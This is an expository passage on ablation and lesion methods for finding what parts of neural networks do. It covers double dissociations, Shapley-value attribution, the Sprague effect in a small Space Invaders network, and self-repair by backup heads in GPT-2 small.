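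The locality assumption fails in the next experiment. Farah and McClelland destroyed only visual units, then compared the activations of the intact functional units with the correct pattern, on a scale where the undamaged network scores 1. With 99% of the visual units gone, the match fell to 0.81 for nonliving things and 0.65 for living things. A unit in this network can reach and hold its proper activation only if other units in the same pattern support it. The functional units of a living thing, about two in number, get most of their support from its 16 visual units, so destroying the visual units disrupts their activation.

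This explains why patients who could no longer recognise animals had often also lost some knowledge of what animals do, a finding that had counted against Warrington's proposal. One patient identified only 58% of animals from non-visual descriptions, such as the farm animal that bellows and gives milk. Someone who accepts locality has to suppose either that the damage also hit a store of functional knowledge or that the brain has a separate store for living things. In the network, visual damage alone impairs both visual and functional knowledge of living things.

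Four variants of the network behaved in the same way, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units. But the designers divided the units into visual and functional by hand, so the network is better evidence about the inference than about the brain.

Another result may reflect the difference between deletion and spoofing. When Farah and McClelland cut 80% of the connections from the name units to the visual units, the network got 66% of named nonliving things right. When they cut all of them, it got 80% right. Farah and McClelland suggest that the few surviving connections fed misleading patterns into the visual units. The gap is only about twice the standard error of either score, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

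### The replies to Farah

The journal printed Farah's article with commentaries, and more followed until 1997. Some commentators agreed with her that the locality assumption was false but saw no reason to accept distributed representation as well. They pointed out that many neuropsychologists had already dropped the assumption without adopting distributed networks. The two issues are separate, because a system could have exactly one unit for each fact and still violate locality if those units excited one another.

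Plaut (1994), in *Parallel distributed processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption*, defended locality. Bischof (1997), in *Locality, modularity, and computational neural networks*, complained that both Farah and her commentators had often used "locality" and "modularity" interchangeably, and argued for a weak form of modularity. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, found Farah's treatment too loose for anyone to evaluate her claims, though they did not disagree with her.

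That last complaint is partly right, because "functioning as before" can mean following the same rule or producing the same activations. Every surviving unit in Farah and McClelland's network still computes its activation by the same rule, with the same weights, but its inputs have changed, so its activation for a given animal is different. Locality therefore holds only for the rules. The same is true of the later layers of the phone after an ablation.

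### Opposite deficits from damage in one place

Farah and McClelland damaged two different pools of units to get opposite deficits. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, found that damage to a single place can produce either of two opposite deficits. His network derived the meanings of written words from their spelling. As Malharin and colleagues describe the results, damage on the spelling side mostly hurt abstract words, and damage to a circuit that cleaned up the meanings mostly hurt concrete words. But random damage in either place could produce either deficit.

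Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simpler network, which had less opportunity to develop modules. It had 51 units for letters and 113 for features of meaning, with no units between them, and learned 80 short words, including the concrete "flea" and the abstract "plea". They trained ten versions from different random starting weights, copied each ten times, and deleted 10 to 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most of the 100 networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units led only to concrete-word deficits.

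They count the mixed result as a double dissociation because neuropsychologists traditionally need just one patient of each kind. That standard is easy to meet with 100 random lesions, because some will happen to hit connections that matter more for concrete words. The deficits are also relative, since performance on both kinds of word got worse. The averages are more useful, and they do differ between the two lesion locations. An engineer who ablates random groups of heads in the phone should therefore report what usually happens, because two runs picked for their contrast could look like a double dissociation even if all the heads did similar work.

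Bullinaria is more sceptical about double dissociations without modules. In earlier work with Nick Chater, he had concluded that a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations, in which items that follow a rule survive more damage than exceptions do. He thinks Plaut's result differs from this conclusion only in terminology. Yet he also reports a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones after damage to the whole of a distributed network. Regular items strengthen one another during training, and frequent items get more training, so an experimenter who compares "regular" with "irregular" items may really be comparing rare items with common ones.

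Bullinaria also warns about size. Some early networks showed double dissociations only because they were so small that individual neurons acted as modules.

### Comparing a unit's activity with the effect of losing it

Medler and colleagues ablated single units in small networks, and separately worked out what each unit responded to when the network was intact. They could therefore check directly whether the deficit caused by removing a unit correctly indicated its function.

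The main experiment used a task with a rule and exceptions, a rough imitation of English spelling. The network receives eight binary digits and has to copy them, but if the first four are 0000 or 1111, it has to flip the last three. So 01101010 stays the same, but 00001010 becomes 00001101. Of the 256 possible inputs, 32 are exceptions.

Researchers trained 20 networks with 16 hidden units each (the units between input and output) and forced one hidden unit at a time to output zero. Depending on the unit, the damaged network got 0 to 51% of the rule items wrong and 0 to 100% of the exceptions. On average, between two and three of a network's 16 ablations did no harm, nearly five harmed both kinds of item about equally, nearly five harmed exceptions more, and about four harmed rule items more. Most networks contained both units whose loss mainly harmed exceptions and units whose loss mainly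 harmed rule items, although nobody had designed them that way.

In one network that Medler and colleagues examined in detail, the effects of removing units mostly matched the units' activity. Ten units each encoded a single digit of the input, and removing these tended to hurt performance on the rule items. Three units responded to the exceptional patterns, and removing them hurt performance on the exceptions. The other three had no interpretable pattern of activity, and removing them had little effect.

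They also measured how much each unit's activation varied across inputs. A unit that is strongly active for some inputs and silent for the rest has high variance, which they took as a sign of specialised structure. This variance correlated with the number of errors after ablation, accounting for 78% of the differences in errors between units (R² = 0.78).

The figure is impressive, but it measures how much damage removing a unit does, not which task is damaged. Part of it may come from the method, because a unit that stays close to zero on every input has a low variance, and setting it to zero changes very little. The relationship was also much weaker in one of the other networks. On a second task, the R² between variance and total errors was 0.81 in a network whose units had a bell-shaped response to their input, but 0.13 (not statistically significant) in a network whose units had the more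 usual S-shaped response.

In the second task, networks with nine hidden units classified logical arguments by their form. Each argument used one of three connectives: "if … then", "or", or "not both … and". In the network with bell-shaped responses, ablating a unit labelled H5 caused 192 errors, all on "if … then" arguments, and ablating H6 caused 192 errors, all on "not both … and" arguments. This is a very clean double dissociation, and anyone who saw only these errors would assign one connective to each unit.

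The units' activity confirmed this for H6, but H5 responded to both "if … then" and "not both … and". Medler and colleagues conclude that H5 has a wider function than removing it reveals. Alternatively, H5 might respond to "not both … and" without the network using the response, just as the phone's encoder might carry unused information about the speaker's age. The ablations fit both readings. An experimenter could tell them apart by changing H5's output on "not both … and" arguments in several ways, including making it larger, and checking whether the network's answer ever changes.

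### The Donkey Kong transistor

A trained network is a difficult test case because even its builders have to infer what its units do, whereas engineers know what every part of a microprocessor is for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the chip from an early Atari games console as if it were a brain. They used a simulation precise enough to run the original games, and treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. Then they removed each of its 3,510 transistors, one at a time, and checked whether each game would still start.

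Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one game in some cases and two in others. By the reasoning of the lesion study, one of these transistors would be for Donkey Kong and another for Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders for binary digits, and none is specific to a game. Presumably one game uses an instruction at start-up that the others don't, and any game written later could use it too. The finding that a transistor matters for one of these three games is therefore unlikely to apply to other games.

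The experiment correctly shows that each transistor is necessary for the game that fails without it, and the opposite failures can't come from a shared resource running low. The only mistake is in the last step of the inference, where the experimenter describes the part's function in terms of the task that failed. Playing Donkey Kong is a behaviour of the whole console, and it involves thousands of small operations that other programs also use.

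Jonas and Kording think that lesions would be more informative if the behaviour isolated a single operation, such as the chip repeating the same sum at every step. They also grant that removing something larger, such as the entire graphics chip, might roughly separate functions. But they regard even correct localisation as only a first step towards understanding, because understanding an adder, for example, also requires knowing how its inputs determine its outputs.

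### From a deficit to a description of the function

The microprocessor and Farah and McClelland's network are both counterexamples to the rule that a part whose loss harms one task must perform that task. The rule fails even with a double dissociation, since both systems produce one. Messy data cannot explain these failures, because the experimenters had complete access to both systems.

If removing one part reliably harms only X, and removing another reliably harms only Y, the safer conclusion is that the parts are not interchangeable and that the two tasks depend on them in different ways. Farah and McClelland's visual and functional units differed, but not in the way the deficits suggested. The transistors whose removal stops only Donkey Kong must also differ in some way from those whose removal stops only Space Invaders. Medler and colleagues go further, arguing that a network can't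 show a double dissociation without some localisation of function. That fits the networks they studied, but it is hard to reconcile with Bullinaria's distributed network or with the opposite deficits that Malharin and colleagues got from random damage to one set of connections.

Chater concludes that double dissociation, as a general principle, can't reliably uncover the structure of a mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits, together with other evidence. That evidence could come from ablating several parts together, or from dissociations in systems more like the one being studied, such as other language models.

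The most useful evidence often comes from tasks chosen to separate the rival descriptions. Warrington's patients happened to provide some. Those who had lost their knowledge of living things also did badly with gemstones and fabrics, while a patient who had lost knowledge of most nonliving things still knew bridges and windmills. Both exceptions may arise because people know these things mainly by how they look, whereas a store for living things would explain neither.

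The engineer with the phone can choose such cases deliberately. If ablating the attention head also causes wrong answers about currencies and national languages, then "capitals" was too narrow a description, and the head may deal with countries in general. If the phone still answers correctly after the ablation when the country is the last word of the question, the head may only be moving the country's name from one position to another.

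## How is credit divided among modules that depend on one another?

Suppose the phone correctly answers 90 of 100 spoken questions about capitals, and three of its parts matter for them. Two attention heads, A and B, both pass on the name of the country, and either one is enough. The third part, C, is the adapter, which every question must pass through. The phone therefore scores 90 if C and at least one of the heads are working, and 0 otherwise.

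An engineer who removes one part at a time will find that the score doesn't change without A or without B, but drops by 90 without C. These measurements are correct, but if she reads them as each part's contribution and deletes both heads, A and B, the phone's score falls to 0. Single removals can also overstate contributions. If a system scores 90 but drops to 0 when either of two parts is removed, the two losses add up to 180, twice the system's score.

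The trouble is that a single removal tests a part only when all the others are present. Suppose the engineer instead starts with all three parts disabled and switches them on one by one, crediting each with the change in score when it joins. The credit depends on the order, so she tries all six:

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 90 |
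| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| C, A, B | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| **Average** | **15** | **15** | **60** |

A earns credit only if it joins after C and before B, which happens in one order out of six. C earns credit whenever at least one head is already working. The averages are the parts' Shapley values, which take their name from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. (A single removal gives the credit that a part would earn if it always joined last.)

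### The formula and its axioms

Let N be the set of all n parts, and let v(S) be the system's score when only the parts in S are working. The Shapley value of part i is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in score when i joins S. The first is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i, since those parts can come in |S|! orders and the parts after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. For A, only S = {C} gives a change. Its weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or one-sixth, and a sixth of 90 is 15.

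Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, which Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, apply to the parts of neural networks:

- *Efficiency*: the values add up to the score of the whole system (strictly, to its score minus the score with every part disabled).
- *Symmetry*: parts that contribute equally to every combination get equal values.
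- *Dummy*: a part that never changes the score gets zero.
- *Additivity*: if a score is the sum of two other scores, a part's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.

The phone example shows why these conditions leave only one answer. The phone's score equals 90 if A and C both work, plus 90 if B and C both work, minus 90 if all three work. In the first term, B is a dummy and gets nothing, while A and C are symmetrical and get 45 each. In the second term, B and C get 45 each for the same reason. All three modules share the last term equally, at −30 each. The totals are 45 − 30 = 15 for A, 15 for B, and 45 + 45 − 30 = 60 for C. Any score can be broken down into terms of this kind, so the conditions always leave only one answer.

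That is a strong argument for the Shapley value if you want to divide a score into shares. It doesn't follow that the network itself works by adding up separate contributions, and the phone plainly doesn't work that way.

For a system with few parts, researchers can test every combination. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested all 16 combinations for AI agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The study replaced the model under test with a weaker language model, Llama3-8B, in some modules instead of deleting them. On operating-system tasks, the success rate was 1.0% with Llama3-8B in all four modules and 60.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four. Reasoning accounted for 45.8 points of the gain, planning for 7.8 and action for 7.1, while reflection lowered the success rate by 0.8 points.

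These shares depend on the substitute, just as the effect of a single ablation does. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the weaker model on a robot task, the values changed. For the reasoning module, 92% of the pairs of tested models kept the same order, but for reflection only 58% did, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Estimating the values by sampling

Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so a system with 19 parts has 524,288 and one with 51 has more than two quadrillion. Researchers therefore draw random orderings, switch the parts on in each order, and average each part's credit across the orderings. One ordering takes about as many runs as there are parts and gives one estimate of every part's credit.

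The average has no systematic error, but it converges slowly. In the phone, A's credit is 90 in a sixth of orderings and 0 in the rest, which gives a standard deviation of about 34. With 100 random orderings, the estimate of A's value would have a standard error of about 3.4, so it could easily be 10 or 20 instead of 15. Making the error ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many orderings.

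The language model Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers, each of which contains eight sub-networks, called experts, and uses two of them for each piece of text. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orderings of the model's 256 experts, which required scoring about a quarter of a million versions of the model and took just under nine days on one high-end graphics processor.

Newer methods need fewer runs. Many fit a simpler function to the sampled scores and calculate that function's Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods with plain sampling on eight problems, allowing about 100 runs per part. The paper's own method had a mean squared error at least nine times lower than plain sampling on every problem.

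### An earlier approach that predicts the damage

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) proposed functional contribution analysis before researchers applied Shapley values to neural networks. The method gives the neurons the contribution values that best predict how well the network will perform after it loses several neurons at once.

*Who Does What?*, a forerunner by Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, predicts performance as f(c), where c is the sum of the intact neurons' contributions and f is a curve that never falls as c rises. Its algorithm starts with random contributions and fits the curve to the measured scores. It then holds the curve fixed and adjusts the contributions to reduce the error, repeating both steps until the error stops falling.

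The algorithm was tested on a network of ten neurons built by hand to be difficult to analyse. Lesioning one neuron at a time missed three neurons that could stand in for one another. Another neuron's activity correlated strongly with performance but did not affect it. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations of lesions, the algorithm identified the important neurons correctly, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the true scores.

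The contributions also provide a measure of localisation, which is their standard deviation divided by its maximum possible value. It is 0 if all neurons contribute equally to a task and 1 if only one neuron contributes. Three networks that had evolved to control simulated foraging agents scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47.

But several sets of contributions can predict the scores equally well. In the phone, contributions of 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for C predict every score perfectly, with a curve that jumps from 0 to 90 between 0.6 and 0.7. Contributions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 also predict every score perfectly, with the jump between 0.8 and 0.9. C looks slightly more important than A in the first set and eight times as important in the second.

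Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, preferred Shapley values because the axioms allow only one answer. They followed a method that Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) had introduced in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. For smell and taste in the worm *C. elegans*, they had experimental results for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight pairs of neurons. They predicted the missing results and calculated Shapley values from the full set. One pair got a negative value for moving towards attractive chemicals, which fits other evidence that it helps the worm avoid toxic ones.

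Single removals can also be tested by how well they predict the effect of ablating many modules together, which doesn't require a definition of fairness. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, repeatedly ablated a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in an image classifier, and gave each filter a score so that the sum of the scores best predicted the result. On new combinations, the predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual results, compared with 0.34 when each filter's score was its single-removal effect.

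### A small network that plays Space Invaders

Jonas and Kording had shown that removing each part of a microprocessor one at a time could be misleading. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested whether combined lesions would do better by comparing single lesions with sampled combinations in a network small enough to trace by hand.

Their network played Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player moves along the bottom of the screen, shooting at descending aliens and dodging their fire. A separate network compressed each frame into six numbers, and the player network received the numbers for two frames so that its input included the direction of the shots. The player network had 12 input neurons, six output neurons for the six possible actions, and one neuron in between, with 51 connections among them. An evolutionary algorithm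 produced both the wiring and the weights, so the researchers' ideas did not shape the layout.

The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. It scored 175 when it received noise instead of the game, and 129 with its weights shuffled. It played poorly compared with people, who average 1,652, but it had learned something that lesions could destroy.

Fakhar and Hilgetag first lesioned one element at a time, starting with neurons, which they lesioned by cutting all their connections. Losing either of two input neurons, −1 and −9, did the most harm, while losing neuron 0 did very little. Then they cut single connections. The worst damage came from cutting the connection that neuron 0 has to itself, not from cutting those that led out of neurons −1 and −9, as they had expected. Cutting that one connection ruined the network's play, even though cutting all 11 of neuron 0's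 connections hardly affected it.

Next they sampled 1,000 orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, and estimated Shapley values from about 70,000 combinations of lesions. Neuron 0 now ranked highest among the neurons, and its connection to itself ranked highest among the connections. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

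The single lesions that most disturbed the correlations between neurons' activities also tended to harm the score most. This agreement made single lesions look more reliable than they were. Both measures came from the same lesions, and the disturbance was unrelated to the Shapley values.

### How a second lesion can undo the first

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". When its activation is higher than that of the other outputs, the player stands still and gets shot. Neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself is inhibitory, which keeps its activation low. This explains all four cases:

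| Neuron 0's connection to itself | Connection from neuron −4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | The network plays |
| Cut | Intact | The network freezes |
| Intact | Cut | The network plays |
| Cut | Cut | The network plays |

Neuron 0's connection to itself restrains its response to neuron −4. When that connection is cut, the response is unrestrained and the network selects "no action". When the connection from neuron −4 is cut as well, there is little response left to restrain, and the network plays again. All the remaining weights stay fixed, so the recovery does not come from relearning or adaptation.

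Neuroscientists call such a recovery the Sprague effect, after James Sprague. In 1966 he reported that cats stopped responding to one side of the visual field after one brain lesion and started responding again after a second. One explanation is that the first lesion leaves a competing region free to inhibit the behaviour, and the second stops that inhibition. The same could happen in the phone if one head made "Canberra" a more likely answer whenever someone mentioned Austria, and a later head cancelled that effect. Removing the later head would cause wrong answers, and removing the earlier one as well would correct them.

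The table also shows where the positive and negative values come from. We can score the network 1 if it plays and 0 if it freezes, and consider only these two connections. If the inhibitory connection is added first, neither changes the score. If the excitatory connection is added first, it gets −1 for freezing the network, and the inhibitory one then gets +1 for unfreezing it. Averaged over the two orders, the inhibitory connection gets +½ and the excitatory one gets −½. These sum to zero because the network plays just as well with both connections removed as with both present.

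Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute neuron 0's high rank to its inhibitory connection to itself, but this can't be the whole explanation. Whenever one of their lesions cut that connection, it also cut the one from neuron −4, and according to them the network plays whether both connections are intact or both are cut. The neuron's high value must therefore come from something else it does when other neurons are missing.

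It is also unclear how common such pairs are. Fakhar and Hilgetag found several more among the connections, but they used only 100 orderings for that search and chose the cut-off arbitrarily. They also studied only one network, which had evolved a clumsy solution in which an added connection suppressed a harmful input instead of the input being removed.

### What a Shapley value leaves open

C gets 60 in the phone because the score depends on C. Any other indispensable part in its position would also get 60, whether it changed the format of the vectors, looked up capitals or merely supplied a constant. In Mixtral, Dixit and colleagues found that the experts in the first and last layers contributed most to naming capital cities, while arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers. An engineer can use these results to decide where to look, but they don't show what any of those experts compute.

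The averages also include many systems that nobody would use. A's 15 points in the phone come entirely from a version in which B is disabled. That version matters if the engineer wants to know how well the phone will work when damaged, but it may not matter if she wants to know how the intact phone answers a question.

The more parts a system has, the more are missing from a typical sample. A part is equally likely to join at any position in a random ordering, so more than half of the other parts are absent in about half of the samples. Mixtral scored zero on a set of school mathematics problems after Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 experts that contributed most to arithmetic. Many of the versions they sampled had a hundred or more experts missing and presumably did little better. *Regional Explanations* (2026) raises this objection to Shapley values for input variables, finding no strong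 reason to average over all subsets when some predict badly and only add noise. A variable's Shapley value can also be near zero because the variable raises the output in some subsets and lowers it in others.

Finally, parts that replace each other can get the same values as parts that need each other:

| Working parts | Either part is enough | Both parts are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
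| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values** | **½ and ½** | **½ and ½** |

*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the first case, with two identical models, to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. This matters to anyone who wants to remove a part, because removing one is harmless in the first case but breaks the system in the second. *MinShap* (2026) makes a similar point about choosing input variables: a variable that adds nothing to the rest can still have a positive Shapley value.

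One remedy is to report several numbers for each part. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) compares what a part adds alone with the least and the most it adds in any combination. Redundancy is what the part adds alone minus the least it adds, and synergy is the most it adds minus what it adds alone. Each part in the table above has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0 if either part is enough, and a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1 if both are necessary.

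In the phone, however, these definitions give head A a synergy of 90 and a redundancy of 0, even though B can replace it completely. A adds nothing when it works alone, because the adapter is missing. The redundancy appears only if one examines A and B as a pair while C is working. Each head then adds 90 by itself, but the two together also add 90. Aghilar and colleagues therefore also calculate scores for pairs, and look for the strongest redundancy and the strongest synergy over all combinations of the other parts.

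They applied this to ten of the heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. By testing all 1,024 combinations, they could separate redundant backup heads from pairs of heads that work together. Three of the ten had shown little effect when patched one at a time. Testing all 144 heads in the model this way would require 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, so someone must narrow down the candidates first.

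## Do the remaining parts take over when one is removed?

Suppose one attention head in the phone adds 3 points to the score of "Vienna", and another head in a later layer adds almost nothing. An engineer ablates the first head, and the score falls by only 1 point because the later head now adds 2. Researchers call this self-repair, meaning that a behaviour partly survives an ablation because other parts change what they contribute. If the engineer looks only at the phone's answers, she will put the first head's contribution at 1 point instead of 3 and probably conclude that the later head does nothing.

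In self-repair, at least one remaining part behaves differently after the ablation, so a record of what each part did in the intact system won't predict how the damaged system performs. Simple duplication doesn't require any part to change. If two heads both pass on the name of the country, one can be removed and the other will still pass it on as before.

### The name-mover circuit

Researchers have studied self-repair most closely in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced a three-stage circuit for this task. Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending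 to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, do most of the copying. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. To check that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the internal representations of names through one head at a time and converted the result into word scores. For these three heads, the input name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

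Two other groups of heads act at the same point. The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same name but lower its score, perhaps to protect the model from confident mistakes. The eight backup name movers do little of the copying until someone ablates the regular name movers.

### Direct and total effects

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which favors redundant parts during training. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

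McGrath and colleagues compare two measures of a part's importance. The final state of a transformer's stream is the sum of everything its parts have added, so researchers can calculate how much a part's own output adds to a word's score. This is the part's *direct effect*. The *total effect* is the change in the word's score when researchers ablate the part and let everything after it respond. In most layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct effect and might also disrupt later parts.

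Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a formula:

**self-repair = change in the word's score − change in the ablated part's direct effect**

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct word's score, and ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", replacing the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the answer's score. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The late feed-forward blocks, which lower the leading answer's score in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. Both responses were strongest in the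 middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. For ablations of layer 23 of 32, the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the later layers' response.

An ablation can have little effect for two reasons, and McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that we can't tell them apart by the total effect. Let one part output x and a later part output f, so that the result is y = x + f. If f always equals −x, the later part erases the earlier one, and y is 0 with or without x. If f is 0 while x is intact and supplies the missing amount when x is removed, y also stays the same. The output x influences the intact system's answer only in the second case, where y = x.

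### How much the model repairs

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by ablating single heads in several families of language models. They focused on the 2% of words or pieces of words where a given head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up part of the loss, but seldom all of it. On average, ablating such a head still lowered the score of the correct word.

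The amount of repair varied so much from one word to the next that the researchers doubted any single mechanism could explain it. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the correct word scored higher without the head than with it. The researchers are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, and such a part still stands out if an ablation shows only a third of its effect. A part of middling importance could easily be misclassified.

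Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. It comes from the last layer normalisation, which divides the model's final state by a scale S that grows with the size of the state. If an ablation makes the state smaller, dividing by the new scale S′ enlarges everything that is left. When nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

**change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect**

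Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the ablated head had a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% of the selected words with resampled substitutes, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. By a rough estimate, this rescaling restores 30% of a head's direct effect.

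Erasure accounts for another part of the compensation. If a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, their net effect is to add 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer often made up for a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect. Different neurons do this on different text, though. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the words examined.

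McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small works in a similar way. When earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love", and lowering its score helps the model predict "war". This behaviour explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. In the sentences about Mary and John, ablating the three name movers leaves the head with less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative name movers. They found that the backup heads respond by a different mechanism.

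### Finding the backups by ablating twice

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the effect of removing a part is hidden by the backups. They used the answer margin, the correct name's score minus the other name's score, which averages 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads set to zero | Loss of margin, one at a time and summed | Loss of margin, all together |
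|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name movers or the backups alone does little harm, but removing both does 1.9 times the damage that the separate effects would suggest. The figure of 0.28 correctly predicts what happens to a model that loses its name movers, but it is far too low as a measure of what they do in the intact model, where their direct effect on the margin is about 2.5.

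Conditional co-ablation is a way to find such backups when nobody has listed them. The researcher supplies a set S of parts that are already known to matter. Every other part u then gets the score

**score(u) = size of u's effect after S is removed − size of u's effect in the intact model**

"Size" here means how far the ablation shifts the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, with more weight on words to which the model assigns higher probability. The second term keeps a head that matters equally in both conditions from counting as a backup. Shapley values average over all combinations of missing parts, but this score uses only one combination, which the researcher chooses. It therefore takes little compute. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, and each needs only two ablations.

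Why not look for backups in the intact model? Gong and colleagues answer with a small constructed example. Let q be 1 if the name movers are working and 0 if they aren't, let b be the same for one backup, and let w be the contribution that the correct answer needs. The output is

**output = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w**

When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, and gradient-based methods also give it a score of zero. A head with the same activation but no connection to the output would get the same results on all these measures. When q = 0, however, the bracket equals b, so ablating the backup removes all of w, while ablating the unconnected head still has no effect.

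On GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight known backups above the other heads. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own score had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model and 0.758 for measuring effects only after removing the name movers. Even so, only four of the top eight heads in their ranking are backups.

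The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues picked 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the output about as much. When they removed these sets instead, the score ranked the backups at 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

Real backup heads are easier to find than the one in the constructed example. Their activity in the intact model already correlates with that of the name movers, and ranking heads by this correlation identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence gives 0.96. The proof doesn't cover either measure, because it concerns only a head's own activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

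The evidence from elsewhere is also thinner, because only GPT-2 small's name circuit has a documented list of backups. For other cases, Gong and colleagues removed a set of heads and measured how much repair was lost when they held each remaining head at its original output. The score agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they removed the strongest induction heads and then ten more heads that the score selected. This always did more damage than removing ten random heads, but in three models, removing the next-strongest induction heads instead did more damage.

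### Every ablation as a dose

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that an ablation activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts are already active in the intact model, where they push against the signal, and that this push disappears when an experimenter removes the signal.

An ordinary ablation can't settle this, because it compares only two conditions. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the signal by degrees. They pair each input with a partner that calls for the opposite answer. If a part's activation is a on the input and a′ on the partner, m is the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to a value v then gives a dose of

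**λ = 2(m − v) / Δ**

A neuron in the phone might have an activation of 4 for Austria and 6 for Australia. If someone asks about Austria, leaving the neuron at 4 gives a dose of +1, the full normal signal. Setting it to 5 gives 0, which favours neither country, and setting it to 6 gives −1, the full signal for Australia.

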